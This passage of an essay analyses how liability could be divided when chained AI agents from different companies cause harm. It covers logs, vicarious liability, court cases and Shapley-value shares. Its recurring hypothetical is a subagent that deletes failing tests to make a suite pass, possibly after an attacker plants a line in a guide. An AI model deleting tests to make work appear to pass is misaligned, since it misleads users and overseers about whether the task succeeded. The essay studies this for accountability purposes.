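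In the web-browsing benchmark, for example, one warning pattern was a badly aimed search query, with a risk score of 0.51. Hu and colleagues trace it to the developer of the agent's search skill, who had not specified what the skill should retrieve. But hard tasks could produce both the bad queries and the failed runs, in which case a better specification would prevent few of the failures. Re-running the same tasks with an improved skill would distinguish the two explanations. The current evidence supports claims about what came before a failure, but not about what caused it or how much each cause contributed. An investigator can still use the list of who maintains each component to find the right person to ask about it.

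### Answering for an outcome without finding its cause

Hu and colleagues consider this kind of provenance the only viable way to make responsibility computable. Srinivasan makes a related legal argument in a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog. Suppose company X's agent hands a job to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's, and the interaction harms someone. California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not settle which of the three companies should pay. Without a record of what passed between the agents, the injured person can hardly prove which agent caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing fault. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log of every handoff and an identity that links each agent to its developer.

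Tracing is useful for more than helping claimants. A company has less reason to improve its agent if it pays the same amount whatever the agent did, and a company whose agent played no part should have a way to show that. Paying for the deleted tests also does not stop the next subagent from deleting more. Preventing that requires knowing what to change.

The opposite position is that a person's or company's role can determine who is responsible for a harm. For example, under the rule in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, a summary of US agency law, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes this liability from liability for negligent hiring or supervision, which rests on the employer's own acts. The injured person has to show that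 the employee wronged them, but not which of the employer's instructions led to it. By analogy, a user whose tests disappeared would have to show that the subagent deleted them, but not what gave it the objective of deleting them.

This position is strongest where tracing fails. Reid and colleagues describe "diffuse causation", in which many individually reasonable actions together cause harm, and an investigator can attribute it only to the participating agents as a group. They suggest assigning accountability beforehand to roles such as system owners and approval authorities. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that there may be no traceable causal connection between an agent's decision and any particular human. An injured person usually can't replay the system, but the company that deployed it can test it beforehand and buy insurance.

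*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court took a comparable approach in June 2026. The court held Google liable for its AI search summaries because they express the company's business activities, and it rejected the defence that users can check the answers. Liability on that ground does not depend on which web page or training text led the model to a false statement. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that people deploy capable agents through limited-liability entities called A-corps, to make the responsible party easier to find.

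Rules based on roles also have drawbacks. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers holding agents built for a specific field to a higher standard of care, but warns that large developers might then leave such agents to smaller companies that build them less safely.

Causes and reasons can matter again when someone disputes the role. Geistfeld (2024), in *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine*, explains that under the prevailing test, an employee who acts wholly from personal motives is outside the scope of employment, so the employer is not vicariously liable. In *Engler v. Gulf Interstate*, an Arizona court likewise excluded an independent course of action that neither furthers the employer's purposes nor falls under its control. A subagent has no obvious equivalent of a personal motive. But if an attacker had planted the line in the guide, the company could argue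 that the subagent was serving the attacker, and a court would then have to ask why the subagent removed the tests. Employers also generally aren't liable for the negligence of independent contractors, and another company's agent may resemble a contractor more than an employee.

Roles can affect which causes an investigator finds. In Du and Chen's tests on teams solving mathematics problems, 95% to 98% of the bad outcomes were caused jointly by an agent that made a mistake and an aggregator that would have prevented the outcome by performing its declared duty. Under their method, an agent's failure to step in becomes a candidate cause only if the agent had a registered duty to step in. A company that assigns duties therefore partly decides which omissions will count as causes.

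The role-based position seems better for compensating the user, who shouldn't have to wait for an experiment on someone else's system. Srinivasan's own proposals partly reflect this. One is joint and several liability, under which the injured person can recover the full amount from any of the companies. Another is a presumption that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility. Neither requires working out each company's causal share first. Tracing matters more when the companies divide the cost among themselves and when their engineers decide what to repair.

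### Identical handoffs, different shares

Srinivasan's remaining option, proportional fault, does need shares, and a complete log of handoffs will not supply them. Suppose X's orchestrator tells Z's subagent to make the payments tests pass, Y's agent sends the subagent a note saying that failing tests may go, and the subagent deletes them. The log contains every word. At least three systems would have produced it:

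| How the subagent responds | X's message alone | Y's note alone | Both | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both messages are necessary | Keeps the tests | Keeps the tests | Deletes them | X 1/2, Y 1/2 |
| Either message is enough | Deletes them | Deletes them | Deletes them | X 1/2, Y 1/2 |
| Only X's message matters | Deletes them | Keeps the tests | Deletes them | X 1, Y 0 |

In all three systems, the subagent keeps the tests if it receives neither message. The log covers only the "Both" column, which is the same in every row, but Y's share is 1/2 in the first two systems and 0 in the third.

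Du and Chen built a physical version of this problem for their benchmark of robot accidents, using two incidents with identical message records. In one, either of two commands is enough to cause the accident. In the other, a lockout stops the second command from having any effect. Any method that uses only the transcript returns the same result for both incidents, so it is wrong about one of them. Recording what each command physically did distinguishes these incidents, but it would not distinguish the rows of the table, because the same events take place in all three systems. Those systems differ only in what would happen in runs that nobody carried out.

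Replays could identify the row if the restored runs match the original closely enough for the claim. Where the messages interact, X and Y would still need a rule for dividing the effect. Du and Chen's system runs such replays, and they offer its verdicts to courts and insurers as evidence, not as a division of legal liability. X and Y could write a rule and a baseline into their contract before their agents start working together.
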